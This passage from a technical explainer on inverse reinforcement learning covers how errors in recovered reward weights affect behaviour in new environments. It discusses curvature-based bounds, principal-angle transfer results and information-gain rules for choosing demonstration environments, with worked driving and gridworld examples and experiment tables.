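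The error also matters to anyone who plans routes for the driver. Suppose the driver dislikes length and ignores time, with weights (−1, 0), but the planner uses (0, −1). The routes chosen with the wrong weights are only 0.008 longer on average on the old roads, but on the new roads their average length is 2.00, compared with 1.24 for routes chosen with the correct weights.

When a soft-optimal agent plans with the wrong weights, its loss, called the suboptimality, is the reward plus β times entropy that it could have obtained, minus what it does obtain. Villin and colleagues write this loss as a weighted average of the new environment's curvature between the fitted and true weights, multiplied by the squared error. It also equals β times the divergence from the fitted policy to the true one, averaged over the fitted policy's trips. For the planner's mistake on the new roads, this divergence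 is 0.76, the same as the added length, because both policies have the same entropy.

### Comparing the old and new curvature

The divergence in a new environment is approximately ½ Δ′H_newΔ, where H_new is the curvature matrix computed from that environment's transitions. The old environment's curvature determined how large Δ was likely to be. A direction is therefore risky if the curvature along it is much greater in the new environment than in the old.

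On the driver's new roads, the curvature along (1, 1) is unchanged, but the curvature along (1, −1) is 100 times as large. For the weights (1.003, −1.003), the approximation gives a divergence of 1.007 nats. The exact value is lower, at 0.873 nats, because the curvature falls as the fitted driver comes to favour C.

If the weights come from n trips on the old roads and the sampling noise matches the curvature, the expected divergence on the new roads is about

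tr(H_new H_old⁻¹) / (2n).

When the two matrices are equal, the trace is m and the formula gives m/(2n) again. For the driver's new roads, the trace is 1 + 100 = 101, so the formula gives an expected divergence of 0.505 nats after 100 trips. The actual average is nearer 0.42, because curvature falls away from (0, 0) and some estimates are far enough away for this to affect the average. To reduce the expected divergence to 0.01 nats, the analyst would need about 5,050 trips on the old roads, or 100 on the new ones.

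Computing H_new requires only the new environment's features and transition probabilities and a weight vector. The true weights are unknown, so the analyst may use the fitted ones, but this can understate the risk. At (1.003, −1.003), the curvature along (1, −1) on the new roads is 0.42, compared with 1 at the true weights, because the fitted policy assigns a high probability to the driver taking C. Evaluating H_new at several plausible weight vectors is safer.

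Errors in the weights can also matter less in a new environment than in the old one. In a town where length and time are equal on every route, the curvature along (1, −1) is zero, so an error in that direction has no effect on predictions. Conversely, the old environment may have no curvature in a direction that affects predictions in the new one. The cyclist's weights on climbing and descending are an example, because rides between fixed endpoints cannot distinguish (−2, 0) from (0, −2), however many are observed. If the cyclist can choose between a café one unit up the hill and a café one unit down, the first pair of weights puts the chance of going up at 12 per cent and the second puts it at 88 per cent.

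### Demonstrations from a second environment

More trips on the same roads multiply the information matrix by a constant, so its condition number stays the same. Trips from another environment add a matrix that isn't a multiple of the first. If the driver's weights and temperature are the same in both towns, the total information from n₁ old trips and n₂ new ones is n₁H_old + n₂H_new, where H_old and H_new are the information per trip in each town.

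| Trips | Information along (1, 1) | Information along (1, −1) | Expected divergence, old roads | Expected divergence, new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 old | 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 200 old | 200 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.253 |
| 100 old, 10 new | 110 | 11 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 50 old, 50 new | 100 | 50.5 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Ten trips in the new town reduce the expected divergence there by a factor of ten, whereas another hundred trips on the old roads only halve it. The ten new trips also reduce the expected divergence on the old roads as much as the additional hundred trips do.

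The analyst does not always need to identify the reward completely. For exactly known policies, Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for when every reward that explains two agents will also produce optimal behaviour in a third environment. The condition holds if and only if observing an agent in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

They illustrate this with a windy gridworld, in which the wind pushes the agent an extra step and its direction is part of the state. Because the agent cannot control the wind, an unrestricted reward is never fully identifiable. After four demonstrators with different wind distributions, however, a fifth adds no information, and the recovered reward produces the optimal policy under an unseen wind distribution. The recovered reward still differs from the true one, but the difference does not change the optimal policy under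 any wind distribution.

A rank condition can hold even when the agents' behaviour carries very little information about the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, two actions and two environments. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in state 1. In one environment, its actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, only one action in state 0 has an effect, and it changes the probability of reaching state 1 slightly. The rank condition for identifying the reward up to a constant holds however small this effect is, but a reward with the opposite sign explains the behaviour of both agents almost perfectly, because neither can do much to reach state 1 or avoid it.

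In a third environment, one action in state 1 keeps the agent there and the other sends it to state 0, from which it always returns. At β = 1, an agent with the true reward leaves state 1 on about 34 per cent of its visits, while an agent trained on the reversed reward leaves on about 64 per cent.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. Each environment has a subspace of reward changes that leave behaviour there unchanged, called the potential-shaping directions. The smallest principal angle between two such subspaces is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward changes behaviour in neither environment. The second smallest, called the second principal angle, measures how clearly the two environments together distinguish rewards that differ by more than a constant.

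Suppose the recovered reward makes both demonstrators suboptimal by at most ε. Then, in any environment with the same states and actions, the suboptimality of a policy trained on that reward is at most a constant times

ε / sin²(θ₂/2),

where θ₂ is the second principal angle. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes this bound four times as large. With a single demonstrator, transfer depends instead on the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. If that angle is small, everything invisible in one environment is nearly invisible in the other, so errors the analyst could not detect do little harm.

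A gridworld experiment tested the two-demonstrator result, with a north wind for one demonstrator and an east wind for the other. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle, and the recovered reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with relabelled actions. The experiment used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator. The constants in the theoretical bounds are large, and with Shannon entropy they grow exponentially as the temperature falls, so the bounds are more useful for comparing environments than for choosing a sample size.

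Principal angles compare only the exactly flat directions. When length and time are the only features, neither the driver's old roads nor the new ones have an exactly flat direction, so the angles cannot distinguish the two towns, even though the divergence differs between them by a factor of 87. The theory covers weak curvature only through its worst-case constants. For a few correlated features, comparing H_new with H_old is more informative.

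### Choosing where to collect the next demonstration

If the analyst can choose the environment for each demonstration, a sensible choice depends on what is still uncertain about the reward. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) base the choice on regret, the loss compared with knowing the reward. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected regret under a probability distribution over rewards, given the demonstrations so far. They collect the next demonstration in the environment where this lowest expected regret is largest.

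Their example is a maze with three goal squares and several lava squares, in which the expert walks to the nearest goal. In a fixed maze, the expert always visits the same goal, so further demonstrations cannot reveal the other two. Their algorithm changed the walls after each demonstration and located all three goals and most of the lava within three rounds. A regret criterion is also unaffected by uncertainty that doesn't change what the agent should do in any available environment.

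Villin and colleagues choose environments by curvature instead. They add up the curvature matrices of the environments used so far, H_total, and compare the result with the curvature matrix H_P of each candidate P. The information gain of P is the largest value, over all directions v, of

v′H_P v / v′H_total v.

A candidate's gain is high if P has strong curvature in some direction where the demonstrations so far have provided little. The rule selects the candidate with the highest gain. After 100 trips on the driver's old roads, the gain is 0.01 for the old roads and 1 for the new ones, so the rule selects the new roads for the next trip.

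The same ratio limits the error after transfer. Once the estimate is close enough to the truth, the suboptimality in P is at most the information gain of P times a bound on the squared weight error, measured in H_total. The rule therefore takes the next demonstration from the environment where this limit on suboptimality is currently highest.

Since H depends on the unknown weights, the algorithm has to estimate it, and an inaccurate early estimate could lead to poor choices. The guarantee therefore requires a warm-up, in which the algorithm cycles through all the environments until even the least-informed direction has enough information. After that, the worst suboptimality across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that depends on the number of identifiable directions. The number of environments affects only the length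 of the warm-up. If the algorithm instead kept cycling through all the environments (round-robin), the corresponding bound would grow with their number.

For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for directions in which the likelihood has no curvature in any available environment. The analyst can reduce this term only by adding environments to the set, not by collecting more demonstrations.

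### Experiments on choosing environments

Villin and colleagues first tested the rule on random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner could use 10 environments and saw 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. They then measured the worst suboptimality over 1,000 unseen environments and averaged it over 20 repeats. In the "uniform" sets, all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree. In the "arbitrary" sets, some environments were much more distinctive than others. The table gives the suboptimality multiplied by 100:

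| Method | Uniform sets | Arbitrary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Regret-based environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniform sets, using several environments mattered far more than how they were chosen, and the information-gain rule selected them almost as evenly as the round-robin. The choice mattered more in the arbitrary sets, where the rule without a warm-up reduced the worst suboptimality by about a third compared with the round-robin.

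The last two rows go against the usual argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a policy. A reward learned in one environment did worse in unseen environments than copying the demonstrator's action probabilities. A reward transfers well only if the demonstrations determine the parts of it that matter elsewhere, and demonstrations from a single environment often do not.

The best results came from the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee does not cover. The required length of the warm-up depends on unknown quantities, so the two-phase method used a third of the demonstrations for it. On the arbitrary sets, this made the final suboptimality in the training environments about 15 per cent higher than with no warm-up. The experiment also had only 10 environments for 100 weights, so the theory probably gives no reason to expect the observed improvement over the round-robin.

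The second experiment used sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals. Without a warm-up, the information-gain rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case suboptimality that the round-robin reached with 100. The two-phase method caught up with the version without a warm-up after about 60 demonstrations. These figures are for the mazes available during training, not for unseen ones.

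About a third of the mazes had no path to any goal, and the rule often selected them. In an open maze with unreachable goals, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all reachable squares have the same reward. The regret criterion would tend to avoid such mazes, because an agent that cannot reach a goal loses little by having the wrong reward. A version of the rule that selected all environments in advance, using the curvature at zero weights, did worse than the round-robin in the mazes, which shows the value of updating the choice as demonstrations arrive.

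Both experiments used one-hot features, with a separate weight for every combination of state and action, so the exactly flat directions came from potential shaping and unreachable states rather than from overlapping hand-designed features such as length and time. The information-gain rule applies to any linear features, and the example of the driver's two towns shows how it would work with correlated ones. However, the experiments do not measure how much the rule would save with correlated features. The experts were simulated agents that followed the soft-optimal policy at a temperature the learner knew. If the learner assumes the wrong temperature, the guarantee has an additional error that grows with the square of the relative mismatch, and more demonstrations do not remove it.
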